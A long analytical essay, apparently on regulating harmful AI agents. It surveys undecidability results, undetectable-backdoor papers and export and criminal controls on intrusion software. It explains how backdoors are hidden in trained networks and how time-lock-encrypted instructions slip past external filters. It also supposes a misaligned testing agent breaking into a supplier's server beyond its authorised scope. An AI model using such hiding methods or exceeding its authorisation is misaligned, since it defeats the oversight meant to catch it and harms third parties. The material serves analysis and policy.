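Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, generalises this to any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. It originally concerned the results programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates it for the actions programs perform, which suits agents better because a program can wipe a disk and never return a result. For any program that may or may not halt, one can write a second program that runs the first without doing anything visible and then, if the first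 halts, deletes a stranger's files. The second program is harmful exactly when the first halts. A perfect harm detector would therefore reveal whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

If a program is going to do something on a list of harmful actions, an inspector who runs it for long enough will see it happen. But the theorem implies that if it hasn't happened yet, the inspector can't tell in general whether it ever will.

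These results concern behaviour, though people sometimes cite them as proof that purpose is undecidable. Cohen's proof also limits capability specifications, because whether a program copies itself is a question about function, and nobody can confirm in every case that a program has only the functions listed. Purpose isn't a property of behaviour in Rice's sense. The household and the thief can run identical programs, and even a detector with unlimited powers would have to give both the same answer, because the program doesn't contain the information about its owner. Undecidability is more relevant to the misaligned agent, where the fault does lie somewhere in the software.

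### Hidden triggers in trained networks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an audit can also fail on a single trained neural network, even though the network is finite and the auditor doesn't need a method that works for all programs. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to secretly charge applicants for telling them how to change a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The hidden mechanism that makes this possible is called a backdoor, and the secret that operates it is the backdoor key.

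Whether the company can hide a backdoor depends on what the bank can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide one in any model. The company uses a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check a signature but only the key's holder produce one. The altered model checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature and, if so, changes its decision. If signatures are hard to forge, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered and original models differ, and accuracy tests give the same results for both.

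The more surprising theorem holds even when the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The company trains the model honestly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the tampered model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. For the first, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which rests on the difficulty of problems about high-dimensional lattices, or grids of points. For the second, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a faint pattern involving only a few of a great many measurements (sparse principal component analysis).

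At the end of November 2026, Anthropic raised doubts about the lattice assumption by publishing new methods, found by a Claude model, that a quantum computer could use to attack two lattice-based encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum gain against less structured lattices, so the assumption behind the theorem still stands.

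The theorem's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the full-access result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas large language models have many layers and trained weights. Later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a program-scrambling technique that remains impractical.

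Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found another weakness in the Fourier-feature construction. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulations than the key's holder can, so the hidden backdoor gives the company no power that an outsider lacks. Their own construction does give the trainer such power. It works for deep networks with a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Tampered and clean networks are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart. This proves that inspecting the finished system can't reveal the tampering in some deep networks,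 although nobody has proved it for the language models that run today's agents.

The bank has options that don't depend on finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues think this handles a supplier that only rents out computing power, but that it is much harder when the supplier also contributes expertise. The bank could also add random noise to each application to spoil the hidden signal, but only if it knows roughly how large the signal is, and a company that expects the noise can design around it. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Supplying the random numbers is the most interesting remedy for regulation, because a rule requiring it would govern how a developer makes a model, regardless of what the model can do.

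### Instructions that a filter can't read

If looking inside a model is hard, an official might prefer to check its inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that sit outside a model and reject harmful requests or answers. Its main theorem is that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there can be a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

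The trick relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, picks a number r, and sets the task of computing

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

This means squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The cryptographic assumption is that without p and q there is no faster route, even with many computers working in parallel. The maker knows p and q and can first shrink the exponent to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, an outsider squares ten times and gets 16. The maker reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 24 and computes 2²⁴, which also leaves 16. If t were a billion, the outsider would need a billion squarings, while the maker's exponent would still be below 40. (Real puzzles use primes far too large for anyone to guess.)

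The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the puzzle's answer as the key, so the instruction looks like random bits. A text generator normally uses random bits to choose among plausible next words. The attacker gives it the encrypted instruction instead, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt, perhaps a chatty question about recipes. The target model recovers the bits from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and follows the decrypted instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect the instruction behind the question about recipes.

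Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for cases where the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the harmful prompts fool every filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual standard for a practical algorithm). This proof needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the model instead publishes a key that the filter can also see, the proof assumes public-key encryption. For filters on answers, the theorem holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but its proof uses a peculiar definition of harm, in which the outside world in effect unlocks a puzzle hidden in the answer.

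The assumptions look sound at present. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit numbers like n. Numbers of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, and an attacker can use a larger number.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot achieve safety, which goes further than their proof. They prove that some models defeat every fast filter, and they concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They answer that contrived flaws tend to become real ones, and cite a supposedly theoretical weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. That is a fair reason to distrust a model from an unknown supplier, but it doesn't show that a filter in front of an ordinary model is useless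 against a thief who types a request for forty phones in plain English.

### What an inspector can still check

These theorems all show that no method can succeed in every case, but an inspector seldom needs one that does. As Evans (2017) puts it in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". In the same paper as the impossibility proof, Cohen notes that any particular virus can be detected by some particular scheme. Cohen's sample virus puts the number 1234567 at the start of each infected file, so a program that looks for the number will catch it. The virus writer can then change the number, the program can be updated to match, and so on.

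A regulator can also restrict which programs it accepts. Amer and colleagues explain that if every program in a class must finish within a number of steps that an inspector can work out from its text, the inspector can decide whether it is harmful on a given input by running it for that long. Engineers have also proved properties of individual systems, including an operating-system kernel. If developers supply such proofs, the inspector only has to check them and needs no general method for analysing programs. A rule that rejects every program without a proof is computable, but it would reject many harmless programs, and no existing technique could produce such a proof for the whole behaviour of a large language model.

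Another option is to control a program's actions as it runs instead of predicting them. A monitor that can observe and block every action can enforce a ban on listed actions without error, even though no inspector could have predicted from the text which programs would attempt them. The listed actions have to be harmful in themselves. Writing a file is ordinary, and if the harm lies in the file's contents, the monitor has to classify those contents, which brings back the original difficulty.

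Undecidability doesn't put a floor under the average error rate, either. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything allowed. It just accepts a long finite list of permitted outputs that covers nearly all normal use. (No single algorithm can produce such lists for every undecidable rule.) But low average error is small comfort when someone is trying to get through. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, a fraction σ of these succeed, and each success costs at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

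$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

however well the filter does on everyone else. With invented figures of one use in 1,000, a success rate of one half and a cost of £20,000, the loss is £10 per use.

### What a missing capability shows

Capability specifications are much more informative about what an agent can't do than about its purpose. If a harm requires a function the agent lacks, the agent can't cause that harm, whatever its owner wants or its training has produced. An agent with no network access, for example, can't attack a network. Having the function doesn't show that an agent will cause the harm, so a specification can rule out a given harm for some agents even when it can't identify any of the others as harmful.

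Cohen gives the extreme example of a computer system whose only function is to display the contents of a file. It can't modify any file, so no virus can spread in it. We can establish this without knowing what the users intend or solving the halting problem. But the system is useless for writing software, just as a shopping agent without a network connection is useless for shopping.

The inference holds only if the harm requires the function. The earlier ban on agents that store passwords failed this condition, because a fraudster's agent could telephone its victims instead. The function must also be absent from the agent, not just from a list of its tools. An agent that can write and run code may have no network scanner among its tools but can write one in a minute. For such an agent, a short tool list is weak evidence of what it cannot do, while a lack of network hardware is still strong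 evidence. Finally, the function must stay absent after updates. Instrumental convergence makes this harder to ensure, because a capable agent may have its own reasons to acquire functions it lacks. Permission systems are meant to prevent it from doing so.

Combinations of agents are the hardest test for capability specifications. Suppose a company has one agent that reads employees' mail but can't send anything out, and another that posts to the company's website but can't open the mail. Leaking mail requires both reading and sending, so each specification, taken alone, rules out a leak. Then someone gives the two agents a shared folder, which adds no function to either. The mail agent saves a summary there, and the website agent publishes whatever it finds there, making the contents of the mail public.

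Cohen described the same failure in military computer systems that divide users into compartments. A virus can't cross from one compartment to another as long as each user has access to only one. If a single user has access to two, it can cross. Information that can get from A to B and from B to C can get from A to C, whether or not B knows about it. The check therefore has to cover every agent that can pass something to another. If R is the set of functions that a harm requires and $C_i$ is the set that agent i has, it isn't enough that every agent lacks some part of R. The whole connected group G has to lack some part of it:

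$$R \not\subseteq \bigcup_{i \in G} C_i$$

A list of an agent's functions may not even show everything the agent can do. Suppose an agent can save files but has no function for restarting itself, and its computer automatically runs everything in a certain folder at startup. If the agent can save a copy of itself to that folder, it will persist, even though persistence isn't in its list of functions and probably isn't in anyone's description of the folder. As Cohen writes, "information only has meaning in its interpretation", and the file becomes a program because of what the computer does with it. Similarly, an employee who pastes an agent's suggested command into a terminal turns the agent's text into something the computer runs. Cohen's analysis deliberately leaves out paths that run through people, but a safety check on office agents needs to include them.

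The one-way inference still holds, but it applies to a described system, including its shared folders and users. That description is harder to write than one agent's specification, and it goes out of date as soon as somebody adds a connection. Cohen notes that tracing exact information flow is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly in all cases. Cautious approximations keep treating safe connections as unsafe, so the system gradually becomes more isolated.

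### How far a suspicious feature shifts the odds

When an agent has the functions a harm requires, whether it is harmful becomes a statistical question. As an invented example, suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 is harmful, and that the ability to hide from other software appears in 90% of harmful agents and 5% of helpful ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/5 = 18, meaning the ability is 18 times as common among harmful agents as among helpful ones, which makes it seem like strong evidence of harm.

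Now take 100,000 agents. A hundred are harmful, and 90 of these have the feature. Of the 99,900 helpful agents, 5% have it, which is 4,995. An official who flags every agent with the feature has 5,085 of them, and only 90 are harmful, about 1.8%. The same result comes from multiplying odds:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 18 = \frac{18}{999} \approx \frac{1}{55.5}$$

The feature raised the odds that an agent was harmful 18-fold, but more than 98% of the flagged agents were still helpful because harmful agents were so rare to begin with. Whether the flag is worth having depends on how it is used. Banning flagged agents would block 55 helpful agents for each harmful one. Asking for a two-page explanation might be reasonable, since the flagged twentieth of the population contains nine-tenths of the harmful agents.

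The table compares this feature with two others, again with invented figures and 1 harmful agent in 1,000.

| Feature | Harmful agents that have it | Helpful agents that have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm if present | Chance of harm if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much commoner among harmful agents | 90% | 5% | 18 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| Equally common in both | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
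| Required for the harm, and common anyway | 100% | 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 0 |

A feature that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate of harm. If every requirement in a specification had a ratio of 1, the specification would carry no information about harm. But a requirement can be worded without reference to intent and still have a ratio well above 1. "The agent copies itself to other machines" doesn't specify whose machines they are, yet few household agents do it. The bottom row again shows a missing capability, in this case network access for a harm such as attacking a network. An agent that lacks network access can be cleared of that suspicion entirely, although having it barely raises the suspicion.

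Several features together can be much stronger evidence than one. If two features each had a ratio of 18 and occurred independently within each group, the combined ratio would be 324 and the chance of harm about 24%. But functions are seldom independent, and a second feature that always accompanies the first adds no evidence. Software that hides, for example, usually also persists, because hiding is of little use to a program that runs only briefly.

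The starting rate matters as much as the ratio. A licensing office that sees every new agent starts from something like 1 in 1,000. A technician investigating a computer that has been sending out stolen files might start from 1 in 10 for each unfamiliar program on it, and the same feature would raise that chance to 67%. The same evidence can therefore justify analyzing a program in detail during an investigation but be far too weak to justify a ban at the design stage.

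The ratios also change once people know the rule. Cohen suggested reporting events that are rare in normal use, but added that an attacker who knew the threshold could keep a virus below it. If most writers of harmful agents dropped the feature the rule looks for, so that only 5% of their agents had it, the ratio would fall from 18 to 1. If half of all helpful agents adopted the feature for good reasons, the ratio would instead fall to 1.8. Rules last longest when they are based on functions that the harm requires, because attackers can't drop them. But these functions include network access, running code and storing passwords, which a great many helpful agents also need.

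## Export controls on intrusion software

In 2013 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, tried to write a rule for spyware by listing its functions. According to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, the Arrangement now has 42 member states that develop shared standards for controlling exports of weapons and dual-use goods. The standards have no legal force of their own, but each member agrees to put them into its national law, so a company needs a government licence to export a listed item.

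### What the drafters wanted

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. As Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying equipment to Libya. Privacy International and other groups pressed the British government to restrict software that let governments intercept email, instant messages and webcam data. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar control list, one for intrusion software and one for systems that monitor traffic across internet networks.

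The campaign was aimed at particular products, including FinFisher and RCS. FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies and, according to a Just Security article, told them that it used weaknesses in software update procedures to install spyware covertly. Hacking Team sold RCS, a similar package, to police and intelligence agencies.

The case for licensing such products doesn't depend on a perfect list of functions. The list only has to be good enough for the sale to come before an official, who can then ask who is buying and why. A company that sells spyware to a police force can say who the buyer is because it knows its customer.

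### The definition, clause by clause

The 2013 definition, which Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) reprint in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, combines a condition on how developers designed the software with a condition on what it does. In logical notation, software is intrusion software (I) when

$$I = (M \lor C) \land (E \lor X)$$

- M: its developers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools".
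- C: they specially designed or modified it to defeat "protective countermeasures".
- E: it extracts data from a computer or networked device, or modifies system or user data.
- X: it modifies the "standard execution path" of a program so that instructions from outside can run.

The phrase "specially designed" is the closest the definition comes to addressing purpose. A program that happens to evade antivirus software doesn't qualify, because nobody built it to do that. Under the general definition in US export law, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties that specifically account for the listed function. Parts and software can be exempt if records from the time of development show that the developers also meant them for uncontrolled products. The developers' plans for what the product would do or fit into can therefore matter, but their views on who should be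 spied on do not.

The words "or modified" extend the definition to people who adapt existing code. In *Rethinking Intrusion Software*, written for Microsoft, Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016) describe a security engineer who downloads files that already contain evasion techniques and combines them to test an idea for a defence. They argue that this counts as specially designing a new product.

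Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely. One example is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory so that an attacker can't predict their locations. Another is sandboxing, which limits what a program can access.

The conditions on what the software does are very broad. Even a word processor meets one of them, because it modifies user data. Bratus and colleagues doubt that modern software has a standard execution path, since thousands of add-ons change how the Firefox browser runs, as its makers intend. The definition therefore relies mostly on M and C to separate intrusion software from other software.

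No clause in the definition mentions the computer's owner or the owner's permission. The household's shopping agent and the thief's identical copy both fall outside the definition because they don't hide themselves or defeat any protection. The NATO group's defensive agent probably falls inside it because it deletes data and hides from malware that may be watching the computer.

According to the law firm WSGR, the definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools (which help people work out how finished software operates), hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), software that enforces copyright restrictions, and some software that manufacturers install. Every exclusion but the last describes a kind of product, so officials can apply it without knowing who uses the product or why.

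### Controlling the equipment around the software

The 2013 list covered systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it. A separate entry covered technical know-how for developing intrusion software. In FinFisher's case, the spyware on a dissident's phone would be intrusion software, which itself needs no licence, but the software that a police officer uses to send it there and read the results would need one.

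The negotiators told Just Security that they chose this structure to curb trade in the systems that spread and run intrusion software without restricting the malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that researchers often use for legitimate purposes. If the list had covered malware itself, an analyst in London might have needed a licence to send a new sample to a colleague in Tokyo.

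The structure confused people, though. Access Now, a human rights group, blames some of the controversy on the definition being separate from the list of controlled items. The technology entry also removed part of the protection, because a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to send an explanation of how to write it.

### Ordinary tools under the definition

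Security companies and researchers soon found that the text covered their own products. Symantec, FireEye and other vendors complained that it included endpoint security software, which protects individual computers, because such products "hook" into a system, diverting a running program so that other code runs first.

Bratus and colleagues conclude that Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites functions in a program's memory, "squarely fits" the definition of intrusion software. Engineers use Detours to patch, monitor and debug software, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, also installed itself by changing the system's execution path.

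Detours clearly satisfies X, but the definition also requires M or C, and nothing the paper quotes from Microsoft's description suggests that Detours evades antivirus software. The paper's argument needs a broad reading of "defeat" that covers any software that works reliably while a countermeasure is switched on. The paper gives a good example of such software, a tool for patching a server without stopping it, which must scan memory for the code that randomisation has moved and so undoes the randomisation. On a narrower reading, many hooking tools would fall outside the definition.

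The table applies the 2013 text to several tools.

| Tool | Built to avoid monitoring or defeat countermeasures? | Result in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Hooking library such as Detours | Only on a broad reading of "defeat" | Disputed |
| Sandbox for studying malware | Yes, if malware counts as a monitoring tool | Possibly intrusion software |
| Debugger | Sometimes | Excluded by name |
| Exploit written to demonstrate a flaw | Often | Intrusion software, so no licence needed |
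| Program that generates such exploits | Its output often is | Licence needed |
| Commercial tool that delivers phone jailbreaks | The jailbreak is | Licence needed |

The sandbox is a particularly awkward case. Some malware stays inactive when it detects that someone is studying it, so researchers run it in a fake environment that conceals their monitoring software. Goodwin and colleagues point out that this hides the sandbox only from malware, not from anyone's defences. But M doesn't depend on whose monitoring the software avoids, and malware that checks a computer for signs of observation is arguably monitoring it.

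A jailbreak removes the manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. Bratus and colleagues describe one that iPhone owners could install by visiting a web page, which used a flaw in the browser to run the necessary commands. Technically this is an attack, but the owner has chosen it. An attacker could use the same flaw to install spyware without the owner's consent, and the definition of intrusion software would treat the two cases alike.

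Naming the exceptions doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier paper, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"*, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) note that the exceptions cover whole products, whereas engineers build products from smaller parts. A debugger contains a module that interrupts another program and takes control of it. If a researcher releases an improved version of that module without the graphical interface, a judge might decide it isn't a debugger.

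Their strongest objection is that the two-step structure assumes a clear line between a program and the tools that produce it. Engineers keep moving work across that line. They write something by hand, then turn it into a library, and eventually build a tool that generates it. Under the 2013 text, a handwritten exploit needed no licence, but a tool that generated it did.

Such tools also have defensive uses. Ordinary software verification checks whether a program meets a safety requirement. Automatic exploit generation uses similar methods to look for a path through the program that an attacker could exploit. Any exploit it finds proves that the bug is dangerous, and developers can fix that bug first. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina also recall an attack technique that strings together fragments of code already present in the target. Software vendors' first defences didn't allow for attackers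 automating the search for fragments. Vendors couldn't test their defences properly until researchers built tools that automated this search, and the 2013 text clearly covered those tools.

But Microsoft's list of potentially affected products was too long. It included Nmap, which scans for open network ports, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, says in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that the control doesn't cover port scanners or traffic recorders because they don't do what the definition describes. Uncertainty about what the control covers can still have effects, though. Goodwin and colleagues cite a British student's dissertation, partly withheld from readers, on ways around a Microsoft security tool.

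### Two proposed replacements

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues proposed a definition based on "exfiltration", meaning the removal of data from a computer. It would cover software designed to send out data it did not create, unless the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator gave informed permission. It would also exempt data that the system supplies as part of its routine operation. Spyware makers couldn't avoid the rule by removing this function, because remote surveillance requires sending data to the person watching. Email and backup programs also send out data they did not create, so the definition would distinguish them from spyware mainly by whether permission was given. An official could check whether the software has a screen for requesting permission, but not who will respond to the request.

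The proposal would also miss an agent that only destroys things, because it was aimed solely at surveillance. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges, and ransomware can encrypt files without sending them anywhere. A rule on harmful agents based on the proposal would need to cover these attacks too.

Goodwin and colleagues proposed requiring licences for "intrusion delivery platforms", defined as software that gains access to a system, evades analysis or countermeasures, and allows unauthorised access or destruction. Their exceptions include testing with informed consent and sales below $1 million. The price limit is meant to separate hobbyists and researchers from governments buying spyware in bulk. Officials can easily check a price, but a seller could stay under the limit by splitting a large contract into smaller ones.

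### The American proposal of 2015

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring licences for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal expressly included products for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses. Rapid7, which makes one such product, Metasploit, warned in its *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that the proposal would restrict many commercial products of this kind.

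Officials would have considered the buyer when reviewing licence applications. They would have looked favourably on exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to government users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have reviewed most other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

But BIS would also have presumed refusal for anything that had or supported rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no fix yet exists. BIS would therefore have relied most heavily on what a tool could do at the one stage where it could have investigated purpose. A tester checking whether a bank could survive a zero-day attack would have started at a disadvantage because of the tool's capability.

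BIS received almost 300 comments. It later reported in the Federal Register (2021) that commenters found the rule too broad, objected to the burden of licensing legitimate sales, and feared that the technology entry could cripple research. The United States dropped the proposal and sought to renegotiate the international text. It failed to persuade the other members in December 2016 but succeeded a year later.

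### The repairs of 2017

The Wassenaar members kept the definition of intrusion software but revised the entries that depend on it. They narrowed the controlled functions by changing "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which refers to directing software planted on other people's machines. They also excluded products limited to basic software updates, which Hinck describes as updates authorised by the system's owner or operator.

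The technology entry no longer applies when people exchange know-how for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, those responsible for getting it fixed, for the purpose of fixing it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for remedying it. The same explanation of an exploit could therefore be controlled in one email and exempt in another, depending on who received it and why.

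These exemptions helped researchers more than they helped sellers of security products. They covered know-how but not command-and-control software, and Hinck was not sure that they dealt with legitimate tools that had other uses.

### The American exception of 2021

The United States finally adopted the controls in an interim rule in October 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). A licence exception lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a licence if the export meets certain conditions. ACE left the listed functions unchanged, but made the need for a licence also depend on the buyer's identity and country, the activity, and what the exporter knows.

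The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, allows exports to most countries but not to the most heavily sanctioned ones. It also largely excludes government users in a wide range of other countries. Private users in a smaller group of countries, including China, qualify only in certain cases. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies generally qualify, as do other private users if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

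A company also can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The 2013 definition had no such condition. An export officer still can't tell from the software whether the owner has given permission, so the rule relies on what the exporter knows on the day of the sale. It fails if the buyer lies convincingly or changes plans later.

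BIS's examples show that the need for a licence depends heavily on the recipients. When a security specialist trains a corporate partner's staff to respond to cyberattacks, in a country subject to the tighter rules, ACE covers the training. If a few of that country's government officials will also attend, the specialist may need a licence for the same course. To decide whether training qualifies for the exemptions, BIS considers the technology the trainer will release, but also who is being trained, why, and what they will do with it.

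Lawyers disagree about how much this permits. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* calls the rule complex but says it broadly authorises legitimate security work. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says ACE depends so much on the facts of each sale that it is useful only for a narrow range of exports. Both can be right, because a large company with lawyers may find that most of its sales qualify, while a lone researcher may not be able to work out whether any do.

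The rule also had a loophole at first, because a hacking tool with encryption could qualify for a separate encryption exception that lacked the condition about unauthorised use. According to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*, BIS later added matching language to that exception.

### The European definition of 2021

The European Union's dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar standards directly binding in every member state, and the EU control list already included intrusion software before 2021. That year the EU added a broader category, cyber-surveillance items. Regulation 2021/821 defines these as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of natural persons by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer and telecommunications systems.

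This definition drops Wassenaar's requirement that the item evade antivirus software or redirect a program. It instead requires the item to be designed for watching people in secret, so it includes a victim, which Wassenaar's definition does not. A tool that attacks only a factory's control system would fall outside the category.

The word "covert" doesn't separate lawful surveillance from repression, because police with a warrant also want to listen without the suspect noticing. The regulation makes that distinction through an end-use control. Exporters need permission even for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item once the authorities have warned them that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities. The European Commission (2016) had proposed stronger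 controls on surveillance technology to protect human rights, and this rule builds that aim into the licensing process. The rule works only if the exporter or the authorities learn enough about the customer to recognize the risk.

### The controls in 2026

American regulations in force in August 2026 still contain ACE with the conditions described above, and the international control text still uses the 2017 wording, "generation, command and control, or delivery". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to several entries, including those on lasers, cameras and parachutes, but none to intrusion software.

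Changing the text has become harder. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that several European countries have responded with national lists. The veto has evidently not stopped every update, since the members agreed on the changes to lasers and other items in 2025. The EU updated its own list again in September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions additions for chipmaking, advanced computing and additive manufacturing.

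There is little evidence on how the controls work in practice. In 2016 Goodwin and colleagues wrote that some governments had granted broad exceptions, sometimes privately to a handful of companies, while others had no clear system of enforcement and saw "little or no licensing activity". They gave no figures for licences granted or refused, and Microsoft wanted a narrower rule. A low number of applications could mean that few products meet the definition, that exceptions cover most sales, or that exporters don't know they need a licence, which Goodwin and colleagues thought was true of many small developers.

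### A penetration-testing agent under the current wording

AI agents can now do much of what human penetration testers do. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Mythos model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish the whole attack.

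An American company could sell a security-testing agent built on a general-purpose language model. At a client's request, the agent would scan the client's network, write exploits for the flaws it finds, and plant a small program on each computer it enters. It would direct these programs from a server and then write a report.

The scanning doesn't require a licence, because BIS excludes tools that find vulnerabilities without exploiting them. The exploits and planted programs may be intrusion software, but intrusion software itself isn't controlled. The part that generates, delivers and commands them is controlled if the company specially designed it to do so. BIS also exempts a testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, so the company might be able to sell a version without that capability. However, BIS doesn't address the other half of the test in that answer, which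 is whether the software defeats protective countermeasures, as many exploits must.

The language model is the hardest part to classify. It writes the exploits, but it can also write recipes and letters, so "specially designed" to generate intrusion software doesn't naturally describe it. The phrase fits the company's additions much better, such as the command server and the instructions for attacking a network. The control may therefore cover the simpler parts of the agent but miss the model, which supplies most of the skill. In June 2026, the American government restricted access to two Anthropic models through an order that, according to ICTRecht's *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5*, didn't rest on an existing category of controlled items.

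The rules that apply also depend on whether the agent encrypts its messages to the planted programs, which has almost nothing to do with whether an attack is authorised. If it encrypts them, as a commercial product probably would, BIS generally classifies the agent as an encryption item. If the company removes the encryption, the same agent becomes a cybersecurity item.

The table assumes that the control covers the agent and that the agent has no encryption except where noted. It excludes sanctions. The agent's ability to attack a network is the same in every row.

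| How the company supplies the agent | Result under American export rules |
|---|---|
| Publishes it for anyone to download | Outside the regulations |
| Runs it for foreign clients from a server in the United States | No export, so no licence |
| Sells an encrypted version for download | Encryption rules apply |
| Sells it to a private manufacturer in France | ACE applies, so no licence |
| Sells it to a bank in China | ACE applies, so no licence |
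| Sells it to a private software firm in China for general security improvements | Licence needed |
| Sends it to the same firm's repair team to help fix a particular vulnerability | ACE can apply |
| Sends it to a Chinese government agency for the same repair | Licence needed |
| Sells it to anyone it knows will attack systems without permission | ACE doesn't apply, so licence needed |

Running the agent from an American server is probably the most important case, because companies commonly sell AI as an online service. BIS's answer concerns a human professional who runs testing software remotely, but the same reasoning seems to cover an agent. The client receives a report and perhaps some planted programs, while the controlled software stays in the United States. The 2013 drafters were thinking of a product that a police force would buy and install.

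Even where ACE applies, its condition about unauthorised use is a poor check on a misaligned agent. Suppose the French manufacturer uses the agent to test its own network, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's server. The manufacturer had agreed only to a test of its own systems, and the American company had no reason to expect anything else.

Export controls don't cover a thief in Ohio who buys the agent from a company in Texas, because nothing crosses a national border. The thief can then enter the address of somebody else's network, and whether that is illegal depends on criminal law.

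## Criminal laws on hacking tools

Breaking into a stranger's network is a crime in most countries, whatever software the intruder uses. Many countries also punish people who make, sell or obtain the software beforehand. Lawmakers who write these offences have to distinguish criminal tools from legitimate ones, and they have mostly combined a test of what the software was designed to do with a test of what the accused intended or knew. Countries give the two tests different weights, which affects who is guilty when a criminal obtains a legitimate tool.

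### The compromise in the Budapest Convention

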